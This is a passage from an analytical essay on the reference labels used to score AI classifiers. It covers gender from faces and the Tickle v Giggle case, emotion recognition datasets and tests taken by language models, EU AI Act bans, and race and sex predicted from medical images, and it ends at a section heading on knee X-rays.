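In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed the academic research on automatic gender recognition and argued that it assumes, before any training begins, that gender is binary, unchanging and visible in the body. Developers assume that gender is binary when they offer two output labels, that it is unchanging when they store a single permanent label for each person, and that it is visible in the body when they expect to recover the label from a face. The trained program's results cannot then count as evidence for any of these assumptions. For example, it sorts everybody into two groups because those are the only outputs it has.

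Keyes concludes that such systems harm trans people even when they work as designed, by treating them as errors or as nonexistent. Scheuerman and colleagues describe a similar harm using two terms from the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star. "Torque" is the strain on people whose lives do not fit the categories applied to them, and the "residual" is whatever a classification leaves out. Adding a third label would meet only part of Keyes's objection, because the developer would still assume that a stranger or a camera can read the right label from a face.

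In *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity*, Scheuerman, Wade and colleagues (2020) argue that makers of face databases seldom examine critically the race and gender categories they use, which makes the databases opaque and less trustworthy. They want the makers to explain where the categories came from and to describe their own position in applying them.

If outsiders should not assign the label, the obvious alternative is the person concerned. In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority* (2009), the philosopher Talia Mae Bettcher gives an ethical reason for this. It does not assume that people know themselves best, and they can be badly wrong about themselves. When people avow a belief or a commitment, they take responsibility for it, and anyone else who announces what they "really" think takes over something that is theirs to say. Bettcher holds that a claim about one's gender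 can be an avowal of this kind, an answer to the question of who one is rather than a report on one's anatomy.

On this view, no instrument could correct a self-reported label the way a better one could correct an error in measuring height. A program could learn to predict what people will say about themselves, and its accuracy at that would be meaningful, but any prediction that differs from a person's own answer is wrong.

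Many people use "woman" to describe a body, and think that what a person says about their own sex can't settle it, any more than it could settle their height. Bettcher answers that trans communities use the word differently, and that the mainstream use isn't correct just because it is mainstream. This is close to the disputes over the proper use of a term that Gallie described, and more photographs will not resolve it.

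One can accept Bettcher's ethics and still object that self-description is the wrong reference for some purposes. Some medical risk formulas depend on hormones or anatomy. A researcher studying whether recruiters discriminate against women needs to know what gender the recruiters perceived in the applicants' photographs, since people discriminate based on what they perceive. Someone counting women in old newsreels can only go by appearance. In these cases the useful label is sex or perceived gender, and it is legitimate to score a program against it.

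I find the objection persuasive within its limits, but it does little to support claims of superhuman accuracy. If the target is perceived gender, the observers define the correct answer, so no program can be more accurate than they are as a group. If the target is sex, a medical history is better evidence than a face, and a doctor can get that history by asking.

 

### Companies that dropped the label

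In February 2020, Google's commercial image-labelling service stopped returning the tags "man" and "woman" and used "person" instead. Google cited its principle against creating or reinforcing unfair bias and told developers that nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance, an objection that applies even to a program that scores 98% for accuracy.

Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the parts of its face service that inferred gender, age, emotional state and several other attributes. It was concerned that inferring attributes like gender could lead to misuse, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. For emotion, it also cited disagreement among experts about what emotions are and how reliably facial expressions reveal them across regions and groups of people.

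Amazon kept its "male" and "female" labels but told customers that the labels describe how a face looks in one image and should not be used to determine anybody's gender identity. This disclaimer is honest and answers part of Keyes's complaint, but it does not prevent customers from using the output in other ways, as an Australian case about a different company's software shows.

### *Tickle v Giggle*

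Sall Grover founded Giggle for Girls, an Australian company whose app was a social network for women only. Anyone who wanted to join had to upload a selfie, and software from a company called Kairos judged whether the face was female or male. Roxanne Tickle, a transgender woman, joined in February 2021 and lost access later that year. By then, different people, offices and programs had given her different labels:

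| Source of the label | Label |
|---|---|
| Record of sex at birth | Male |
| Birth certificate reissued in September 2020 | Female |
| Tickle's own account | Woman |
| Kairos software, February 2021 | Female |
| Giggle's human reviewer, around September 2021 | Male |

The software was right if the correct label is Tickle's self-description or the sex on her current birth certificate, and the reviewer was right if it is her sex at birth.

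The trial judgment in *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (Bromwich, 2024) describes how the screening worked. Kairos purportedly detected gender with 94% accuracy. Grover said she had selected that level so that a poor photograph would not keep women out, while most men would still fail. Customers cannot normally choose a program's accuracy, so she was probably describing a threshold. Bromwich accepted that Giggle had deliberately set the software to err towards letting people in.

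Grover told the court that she had thought the software was uncontroversial, calling it "the digital equivalent of what human beings do every day in perceiving sex". She had taken "gender detection" to mean detecting biological sex, though nothing in the judgment suggests that Kairos had promised her the software would do this.

Grover, her mother and a friend then took shifts checking the selfies of users whom the software had admitted, though Bromwich thought Grover probably did most of the checking. They blocked a substantial number of these users. Grover did not remember Tickle's picture, but said, "I would have seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked".

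This review could catch people the software had wrongly admitted, but not those it had wrongly rejected, because Giggle received no notice when the software turned somebody away. A woman wrongly rejected had to email and complain. Grover said that she looked at such complainants' photographs, but also that the company at times received hundreds or even thousands of emails from "males" and routinely deleted them or left them unread. Nobody could have worked out from these checks how often the software wrongly excluded women, under any definition of "woman".

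Grover argued in court that sex at birth was the only valid basis for calling anyone a man or a woman. Tickle relied on her identity and legal recognition as a woman, and argued that Giggle had treated her worse than a cisgender woman (one whose gender matches the sex registered at her birth). Australia's Sex Discrimination Commissioner, who assisted the court without taking a side, submitted that a person's sex under the Sex Discrimination Act can change, and that determining it may involve their body, their legal records, and how they present and are recognised socially.

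Bromwich accepted the Commissioner's submission. He did not fully define "sex", because it was enough that Tickle's birth certificate recorded her as female. He held that Giggle had discriminated against her indirectly by requiring users to look like cisgender women, which put transgender women at a disadvantage. He awarded her A$10,000. Her claim of direct discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of her gender identity, failed because she had not proved that Grover knew she was transgender.

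Both sides appealed. Giggle's lawyers argued that the company had excluded people by the sex they appeared to be, regardless of their gender identity. Perry, Abraham and Kennett rejected this argument in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* in May 2026. Perry, who addressed the point in her reasons, relied on the Act's definition of gender identity, which includes a person's gender-related appearance as well as their sense of themselves. Grover did not need to know that Tickle was transgender, because she had a policy of excluding transgender women and applied it by judging Tickle's face.

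The judges also had to decide whom to compare Tickle with. Giggle proposed a cisgender man, whom it would also have blocked, so by that comparison it had treated her equally. Perry chose a cisgender woman, whom Giggle would have admitted. In Perry's view, comparing Tickle with a man would repeat the discrimination the Act was meant to prevent. The court found two acts of direct discrimination, the exclusion and the refusal to readmit her, and raised the award to A$20,000.

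Giggle also argued in its defence that an online refuge from men was a "special measure", which the Act permits in order to achieve real equality between men and women. Both courts held that such a measure can be a defence to a claim of sex discrimination but not to a claim of gender identity discrimination. *Special leave denied in Giggle v Tickle* (2026), a post by the legal blog Law and Religion Australia, argues that this reading is deeply flawed, and adds that the appeal judges acknowledged it was not the most natural one.

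On 10 September 2026 Australia's highest court, the High Court, refused Giggle permission to appeal. It saw no reason to doubt the lower court's reading of the special measures provision. Law and Religion Australia points out that such a refusal sets no binding precedent, and that this one did not address the meaning of "sex". The appeal judges had not needed to settle that question either. The Catholic Herald's *High court rejects Sall Grover's appeal in transgender discrimination case* reports that Grover had argued sex was "binary and immutable" and now intends to leave the country.

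In *For Women Scotland* (2025), the UK Supreme Court held that "sex" in Britain's Equality Act means biological sex. A developer who wanted the legally correct sex label for Tickle's selfie might therefore need "female" in Australia and "male" in Britain.

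## Emotion from faces

Disputes about gender usually involve a document or statement that somebody can consult, but a passing emotion leaves no such record. If an online photograph shows a stranger scowling, the developer of an emotion classifier generally can't find out what the stranger felt and has to get the label from another source.

Developers use the term "emotion recognition" for at least three different tasks. Suppose a director asks an actor to look angry, most viewers think she looks disgusted, and she is in fact bored. "Angry" is the expression posed, "disgusted" is the emotion observers attribute to her, and "bored" is the emotion felt. A program that outputs "disgusted" is right only about the emotion observers attribute to her. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) argue in *Faking It Isn't Making It* that psychologists have also failed to separate these tasks, because they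 treated expressions as directly showing what people feel. Traditional experiments used posed faces, which can't be used to measure how well people recognize feelings because the person posing may not have felt the emotion.

### Labels from search engines

FER2013, a standard collection of faces for testing emotion classifiers, was created for a contest. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how its makers combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age and ethnicity, and ran the resulting phrases through Google's image search. Human labellers removed pictures that seemed wrongly labelled. The organisers then sorted the emotion words into seven categories: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The finished collection has 35,887 grey images of 48 by 48 pixels.

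A FER2013 label is a word that a search engine associated with a picture and a labeller did not reject. Nobody asked the people in the photographs what they felt, so the label records the emotion attributed to them.

In a small experiment, Goodfellow found that people matched these labels 65% of the time, give or take five points. The winning program scored 71.2%, and *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) puts the best published score at 75.2%. The programs had learned from thousands of labelled examples. The labellers also had an easier task than the people in the experiment, because accepting the suggested label "angry" for a scowl is easier than choosing it over "disgust" without a hint.

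Many later papers compare their programs with the human figure, not always accurately. *Facial Emotion Recognition* (2021) reports a program that scored 73.28% and gives human performance as about 65.5%. In the contest report, 65.5% is the score of a group of neural networks in which only the last layer was trained, so the later paper's figure may be a copying error. The error makes little difference to the comparison, but the human baseline is low if networks with so little training can reach it.

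Goodfellow also collected 1,500 pictures of members of his laboratory acting out the seven expressions. Each picture's label was the expression the person was trying to pose, so there could be no labelling mistakes. People still matched only 68% of the labels, again give or take five points. He concluded that label errors did not make FER2013 much harder for people. However, bad acting could have lowered the score on the posed pictures as much as stray search results did on FER2013, a possibility he partly acknowledged.

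AffectNet, a larger collection, also used search engines, but its labels come from 12 trained annotators at the University of Denver. *AffectNet* (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017) reports that, of the pictures found with words for fear, the annotators labelled 4% as fearful and 28.6% as happy. Of those found with words for anger, they labelled 12.2% as angry and 29.5% as happy. Search words are evidently a poor guide to how a face looks, so FER2013's labels depend heavily on how carefully its labellers removed the mismatches.

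Most of AffectNet's 450,000 labelled images had only one annotator each because of the budget. Two annotators independently labelled 36,000 of the images and agreed on 60.7%. They agreed on about 80% of happy faces but only about half of neutral ones. When annotators rated faces on scales instead, they agreed more about how positive or negative a face looked (a correlation of 0.82) than about how excited or calm it looked (0.57). *Label quality in AffectNet* (2021) found the same pattern with new raters. In *Learning Grimaces by Watching TV* (2016), at least four people labelled each face from FER2013 and two other collections. Their agreement ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

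The doubly labelled images became AffectNet's test set, so its makers had to settle the disagreements. If one of the two annotators had chosen the emotion in the original search, that label won. This settled 29.5% of the disagreements, and a random pick settled the rest. Chance therefore decided the label for

0.393 × 0.705 ≈ 28%

of the test images. Even a program that knew both annotators' answers and the search word could expect to match only half of those, which would limit it to about 86% overall. A third annotator with similar judgement would presumably score about 61%. A program that scored 70% would thus be superhuman by the usual comparison, although a coin toss had produced more than a quarter of the correct answers.

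### Does a scowl mean anger?

The source of the label would matter much less if faces reliably showed feelings. Basic emotion theory, which the psychologist Paul Ekman made famous, holds that a small number of emotions each have a characteristic expression that people everywhere recognise. If so, observers would usually identify the emotion a person was feeling.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence for reading emotions from faces. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they identified three shortcomings in the evidence. Reliability is limited because people express the same emotion with different facial movements on different occasions. Specificity is lacking because the same movement can accompany several emotions or none, as when people scowl in concentration.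 Generalisability is limited because researchers had not sufficiently accounted for culture and context. Microsoft cited this kind of expert disagreement when it withdrew its emotion labels.

Invented numbers show how the first two shortcomings combine. Suppose people scowl in 30% of the moments when they are angry and in 10% of all other moments, and that they are angry 5% of the time. The chance that a scowling person is angry is then

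(0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%.

If observers label every scowl "angry", a perfect scowl detector will always match their labels but will be wrong about whether the person is angry in six cases out of seven.

Even professional actors do not pose emotions in a standard way. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with moderate reliability and specificity. Viewers' judgements of the same face also depended on whether they had read the scenario.

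Defenders of the link between faces and feelings have two main replies to sceptics. The first is that people follow social conventions, which Ekman called "display rules", about when to hide or exaggerate what they feel, so a blank face at a funeral does not show that grief has no expression. The second is that sceptics rely on research that was too narrow. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* criticises most earlier work for using small samples and looking for six prototypical expressions. Its researchers showed 2,185 evocative videos to people in North America, Europe and Japan, recorded their faces and asked what they felt. People reported at least 21 distinct emotions. Facial responses to a video predicted the average reported experience very well, and the movements had largely the same meaning across cultures, although many Japanese expressions were subtler.

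This is good evidence that faces carry information about feelings, and it uses the right labels, because the people who had the feelings supplied them. But the strong predictions concern averages over many viewers, and averaging can make a weak link look strong. Suppose one viewer's facial movements have a correlation of only 0.2 with the feeling a video typically produces. If viewers' individual quirks are independent, the correlation for the average of 100 viewers is

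√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/100)) ≈ 0.90.

The study reports high variability between individuals, some of which reflects real differences in what they felt. This makes its results easier to reconcile with Barrett's review than the dispute suggests. An advertiser could learn from a hundred faces whether a film is funny, but an employer would still learn little about an employee's mood from watching one face on a video call.

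### The Eyes Test

Several recent claims that AI is better than people at recognising emotion rely on tests that psychologists wrote for humans. The best known of these tests is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, which has 36 photographs of the area around the eyes. For each one, the test-taker picks which of four words, such as "serious", "ashamed", "alarmed" and "bewildered", best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. The psychologist Jeremy Wilmer, quoted by Schmeidel in *An accurate and inclusive test of mindreading*, says the photographs show white celebrities and came from British tabloids of around 1995.

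In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test Revised Version*, Baron-Cohen, Wheelwright and colleagues (2001) explain how they chose the correct word for each photograph. Two of them proposed an intended word and three alternatives. They then showed each item to eight judges and kept it if at least five chose the intended word and no more than two chose any one alternative. They rewrote items that failed and tested them on new judges. Finally, they gave 40 items to 225 people and kept those where at least half chose the intended word and no more than a quarter chose any one alternative.

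Four items failed the final test. On one of them, 32% of people chose the intended word and 40% chose a word that was meant to be wrong. The researchers dropped the item rather than make the more popular word the correct answer. They wrote that they relied on consensus because there is no objective way to tell which mental state lies behind an expression.

The consensus also depends on who is asked. In *The "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" Test shows poor psychometric properties*, Higgins, Ross and colleagues (2022) gave the test to 1,181 adults representative of the US population, and nearly a quarter of the 36 items failed the original criteria. They also cite evidence that scores rise with vocabulary, which may give a language model an advantage unrelated to faces.

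In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, beat people on this test. In *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024) also tried a newer multiracial version, because the model might have seen the widely used original during training. The newer version first appeared online after GPT-4o's training data ended. The model beat people on that version too, but it was more accurate on white faces than on others, while the human participants showed no such difference.

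Strachan and colleagues then turned the pictures upside down. People did somewhat worse, but GPT-4o's accuracy fell much further, dropping below the 25% expected from guessing on the multiracial test. Its mistakes also changed. People tended to mistake a threatening face for an angry one whether it was upright or inverted. GPT-4o made the same mistake with upright faces, but with inverted ones it answered "scared", the word people were least likely to choose. The model had evidently learned to match people's answers on ordinary pictures without processing faces as people do.

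*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) compared GPT-4o with much larger samples of people. Without worked examples, GPT-4o scored 89% on the original test, while 17,680 people averaged 71%. On the multiracial version it scored 81%, while 9,295 people averaged 62%. The best human score on the original test was 100%, which GPT-4o did not reach in any run. But when the researchers compared people with all of GPT-4o's runs, including those in which it was first shown ten solved items, its 97th-percentile score was about four points higher than theirs.

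The result reversed when Akben and colleagues let groups vote. They drew random groups of 5 to 90 people, took each group's most popular answer, and did the same with repeated runs of GPT-4o. On the original test, they estimated an accuracy of 99.8% for the human groups and 95.9% for the GPT-4o groups. They attribute the human groups' result to the wisdom of crowds, but a crowd also approved the answer key, so a large group of similar people will score close to 100% by construction. The GPT-4o figure is more informative because voting removes errors that vary from run to run and leaves those the model repeats. Strachan and colleagues had found that the model tends to choose the same wrong word each time.

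A high score on the Eyes Test shows that a model can predict which word most people will choose for a picture. A picture editor could use that skill to predict how a portrait will strike readers. The score is not evidence that the model can tell what the person in the picture felt. Suppose a politician was smiling for the camera but was privately furious. If most people chose "friendly", the answer key would list that as correct, and a program that somehow detected his fury and answered accordingly would lose a point.

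### Emotional intelligence tests

Other tests don't use faces. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five published tests of short written scenarios. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for humans.

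| Test | Task | What makes an answer correct | Models' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a difficult situation | Experts' judgement | 78% |
| STEU | Say which emotion a situation most likely causes, or the reverse | Appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a way of evaluating events | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Patterns of cues from theory and earlier experiments | 85% |
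| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have in a stressful moment at work | A list of helpful and harmful strategies | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose how to respond to someone else's emotion at work | Conflict management theory | 75% |

Schlegel and colleagues took the human figures from the tests' original validation studies rather than recruiting people for this comparison. On the STEM, for example, 112 Australian undergraduates averaged 52%.

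The Eyes Test takes its answers from a vote of the public, but these tests do not, so most people can be wrong, though what they are wrong about varies. In one STEU item, Alfonso's unpleasant supervisor leaves, and test-takers choose whether he is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. Hardly anyone will object to "relief", and appraisal theory can explain why it fits. But Alfonso is fictional, so he has no actual feeling that could prove the theory wrong.

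The answers are more debatable when the question is what to do. In one GECo item, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. The options include comforting him and risking being late, cancelling the meeting to have coffee with him, and offering to talk another day. Considerate people could disagree, and their answers might depend on how their workplace treats lateness. The correct answer comes from a theory about which of five conflict styles suits which circumstances, and each style is correct in exactly four of the 20 items. A model that had learned the theory from textbooks would do well here even if its advice worked badly in practice.

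Schlegel and colleagues cautiously conclude that the models' answers are consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that language models outscored people on the STEU and another written test.

In the second half of their study, Schlegel and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, including the correct answers. Each of the 467 participants took an original test and its new version. The two versions were equally difficult on average, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.46. "Emotional intelligence" scores on the new versions measured how closely a person agreed with a language model.

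### What would count as reading a feeling

To show that a program can identify what people feel, researchers would need labels from the people whose faces it analyzes, recorded close to the moment they had the feeling. Some datasets include such labels. Mollahosseini and colleagues describe one, DEAP, in which 32 people watched music videos and rated their own reactions while researchers recorded their faces and brain activity. The expressions should be spontaneous, and researchers should score the program on individual moments, because averages can hide how often it is wrong about a given person.

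A further check would be to compare the program with a second one that predicts the viewer's emotion only from which video is playing. Most people find a sad film sad, so the second program will often be right, and only the first program's improvement over that score shows how much the face adds. Human observers given the same footage of the viewer as the first program would provide the human baseline. As with the dating-site photographs, a program could properly be called superhuman on this test.

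Self-reports can also be wrong. Someone may call their anxiety anger, or not admit to envy. Researchers would therefore also want the program's labels to predict other things, such as what people do next. If the program labeled someone angry, and the person denied it but then behaved as angry people usually do, that would be some evidence that the label was right. One such case would prove little, but the evidence would be strong if the pattern held across many people.

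### The EU's rules

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. EPIC (2024), a US privacy organisation, says the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. On that reading, the ban would not cover software that judges employees' moods from the wording of their emails.

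The Act also distinguishes an expression from the emotion behind it. Under Recital 18, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, detecting a smile, a frown or a raised voice is not emotion recognition unless somebody uses it to infer an emotion. So an employer's software may report that a worker is smiling but not that she is happy. The recital also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a system that warns a tired pilot is not covered.

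The lawmakers gave their reasons in Recital 44, which ai-act-law.eu publishes as *Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems*. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of these systems and listed limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same shortcomings Barrett and her colleagues had identified. They added that the systems are intrusive, could lead to discrimination, and operate where employers and schools already hold power over the people they monitor. Better classifiers could answer the scientific objection, but they would strengthen the concern about intrusion, since a worker has more to fear from a camera that can actually detect resentment.

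A separate ban prohibits using biometric categorisation systems, which sort people into categories based on their biometric data, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. There are exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets and for some police work. The list does not include gender, so the ban does not cover commercial gender classifiers. The recital on this ban mostly restates it and makes no comparable argument about scientific reliability. Even a system that inferred sexual orientation correctly every time would be illegal.

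Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not suspend existing prohibitions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The amendment did delay the stricter requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition where the Act still permits it. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. The amendment did not postpone the duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them, which has applied since 2 August 2026. In late 2026, a shop that guesses customers' moods from camera footage therefore mainly has to inform them under the AI Act, although data protection law also applies.

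## Race, sex and pain from medical images

Developers of emotion classifiers struggle to get labels from anything but the face, whereas hospitals have sources other than the image. A patient's file usually gives their sex and often their race, and a patient with a bad knee can say how much it hurts. Researchers have used these labels to train classifiers to predict things from images that doctors read poorly or not at all. Anyone with access to the file can check these predictions, even if they couldn't have made them from the image themselves.

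### Sex from the back of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, wanted to know whether such photographs also contain signs of heart disease risk. They trained neural networks on images from 284,335 patients. Some came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and the rest from EyePACS, a US service that screens for diabetic eye disease. Among other things, the networks predicted each patient's recorded gender, with an AUC of 0.97 on new patients from both sources. (Later papers mostly call this label "sex", and few patients' records will depend on the choice of word.)

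Nobody had established how well sex could be predicted from a retina, so Poplin and colleagues had no human baseline and compared the networks with chance. The claim that the networks are superhuman therefore rests on eye doctors' general experience.

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues noted in a 2020 letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, that nobody had yet replicated the result. Later replications scored lower. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) built a classifier with a tool that requires no programming, and described it in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* gives the classifier's AUC as 0.93 and its accuracy as 86.5%, falling to 78.6% on outside data. The same article describes a classifier by Munk and colleagues that reached an AUC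 of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. The retina clearly carries information about sex, but the original AUC of 0.97 is at the top of the range.

What the networks detect is less clear. Poplin and colleagues mapped the regions that mattered most to each prediction and showed the maps to ophthalmologists who did not know which prediction each one was for. The maps for gender mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. However, the maps came from smaller networks trained for that purpose, not from the ones that scored 0.97. Munk's classifier also relied on the disc, but Korot's relied on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. Even a reliable map shows only a location, not whether the disc's size, shape or colour matters.

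Another approach starts with features that people can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes a regression that predicted sex from the angles of blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc, and the colour around it, with an AUC of 0.78 in young adults. Women's retinas had more green and blue and a more oval disc, and one of the main arteries ran closer to the fovea. These differences account for at most part of the signal. In 2026, *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the features behind the networks' predictions as "elusive".

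If measurable differences exist, people may be able to learn to see them. A training experiment could test this. Participants first guess the sex of the patient in a set of photographs. They then practise on other photographs, seeing the correct answer after each guess, and take a second test on new patients. A control group practises without the answers. Some of the test photographs should come from a different clinic, in case the trainees have learned to rely on image features specific to one camera.

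If training raised people's accuracy from 50% to, say, 70%, it would mean that the original human baseline had measured unfamiliarity as well as the limits of human eyesight. The same objection applies to the untrained judges of dating-site photographs. No improvement after thousands of examples would be much better evidence that the network detects something people can't. Trainees might also acquire some of the network's skill without being able to say what they had noticed.

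### Race from X-rays

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or white. They define race as "a social, political, and legal construct" that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. The networks had AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and still had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on. Networks that distinguished only Black from white patients had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

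Radiologists generally believe that identifying a patient's race from medical images is nearly impossible. Gichoya and colleagues did not test them, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging*. Three board-certified radiologists judged sex fairly well from 480 chest X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, but they were barely better than chance at race. A model trained on X-rays and their written reports, with a simple regression added to predict race, reached an AUC of 0.78 for Black patients.

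This is a proper human baseline, but the radiologists were experts in disease, not in the task they were given. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the Gichoya study, that radiologists don't routinely know a patient's race when they read a scan. Their daily work therefore gives them little chance to learn any connection between race and what a scan shows.

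Gichoya and colleagues tried hard to find out what the networks were using. Their main tests were these:

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Predict race from density and age, without the mammogram | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |
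| Bone density | Cap the brightest pixels and train on the altered X-rays | about 0.95 |

In the first four tests, a low score counts against the explanation, because the factor alone could not do what the image did. In the last test a high score counts against it, because the network managed without the information. (The researchers accept that some bone may have remained visible.)

The researchers also could not trace the signal to any one part of the image. In the earlier version, removing any ninth of the image left the AUC at about 0.91, and a network given only one ninth scored between 0.60 and 0.88. Networks still did well on images filtered so heavily that radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. They predicted race better than chance even from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

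These results rule out simple explanations, but they don't rule out a combination of many small ones. Suppose an X-ray contains 30 independent features, and that the average for Black patients differs from the average for white patients by half a standard deviation on each. If the features follow bell curves of equal width, then k of them together give

AUC = Φ(0.5 × √k / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. One feature gives an AUC of 0.64, and all 30 give 0.97. Removing any one of them changes the total by less than 0.01. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude, wrongly, that none of them mattered.

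Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge that a combination could be partly responsible, and one of their results gives this some support. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, the AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore contribute more than the diagnoses alone suggest, although balancing the data may also have left the network with fewer training examples.

Much of the later work points to how hospitals take the pictures as a source of the signal. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the shades of grey rather than the body's structure. According to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, they identified race from the number of pixels of each shade, without information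 about the pixels' positions. Sutariya and Petersen also cite a study by Lotter that found that the direction of the X-ray beam was a major contributor. Technicians often X-ray patients on a ward from the front with a portable machine, and these pictures vary more in exposure. If patients of one race have portable X-rays more often, the type of picture is a clue to race.

*RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using an AI system that describes how two sets of scans differ. The system attributed the predictions to how the images were taken, not to anatomy. This is weak evidence, because the system's top answer was right only 47% of the time on its developers' own benchmark.

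Another experiment shows how hard it is to identify the cause. For *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), researchers generated chest X-rays that made a classifier more or less likely to answer "Black", and asked a panel to interpret the changes. More visible bones raised the probability, while a larger upper lung and higher collarbones lowered it. The panel could see these changes but could not explain why they affected the classifier's answer. They suspected that the collarbones were a sign of the beam's direction, but in that case higher collarbones should have raised the probability.

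Studies of the heart also suggest that the signal often lies outside the organ of interest. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2024) reports that a network could predict race from heart MRI scans even after the researchers had removed the heart from the images. It did poorly on images cropped tightly around the heart, and it responded most to fat under the skin and to image artefacts. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks could accurately predict age and sex, but not race, from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their limited success with race seemed to come from other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

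Gichoya and colleagues reasonably reply that their networks worked across hospitals and also when all the images came from one machine or one site. This makes a quirk of a particular hospital an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out a practice that many US hospitals share, or differences in how often patients at the same hospital need a portable X-ray.

### Predictable without being biological

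A category need not be biological for a network to find it in an image of a bone or a lung, even when nobody can see it there. Suppose dentists on one side of a border prefer metal fillings and dentists on the other side prefer white ones. A network could then tell from a dental X-ray which country somebody grew up in. Nationality would still be a matter of law, and the network would be detecting one of its effects.

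Race can leave traces in similar ways, through differences in work, illness and medical care. Some traces may be anatomical. Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have denser bones on average, and self-reported race also correlates with ancestry. But even a strong correlation with anatomy does not mean that anatomy determines a person's race. Gichoya and colleagues note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. If two brothers with indistinguishable X-rays describe their race differently, both reference labels are correct by the study's definition, and a network that gives them the same answer must be wrong about one of them.

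The labels also depend on how hospitals record race. The researchers left out Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them inconsistently, and in one dataset race was unknown for 28% of patients. An AUC of 0.98 therefore measures how well a network can separate patients whom US hospitals had recorded under one of three racial categories.

A network that can predict race does not necessarily use it when diagnosing disease. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, added a new final layer, and could predict race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen got 0.64 when they used only frontal images, limited the data to one image per patient and took other precautions. Cropping the X-rays to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on data from another hospital, with almost no loss of diagnostic accuracy, but made no difference on data from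 the original hospital. They also cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which racial differences in missed diagnoses tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Gichoya and colleagues overstated their findings when they wrote that models "appear to make use of this capability", since their study did not test that.

Banerjee and colleagues warn that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, a radiologist looking at the same images could not tell. A hospital that records race can detect such errors by comparing the model's error rates for Black and white patients. Gichoya and colleagues recommend this kind of audit. It requires reliable diagnoses as well as race labels, but nobody has to be able to see race in an X-ray.

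### Pain from knee X-rays

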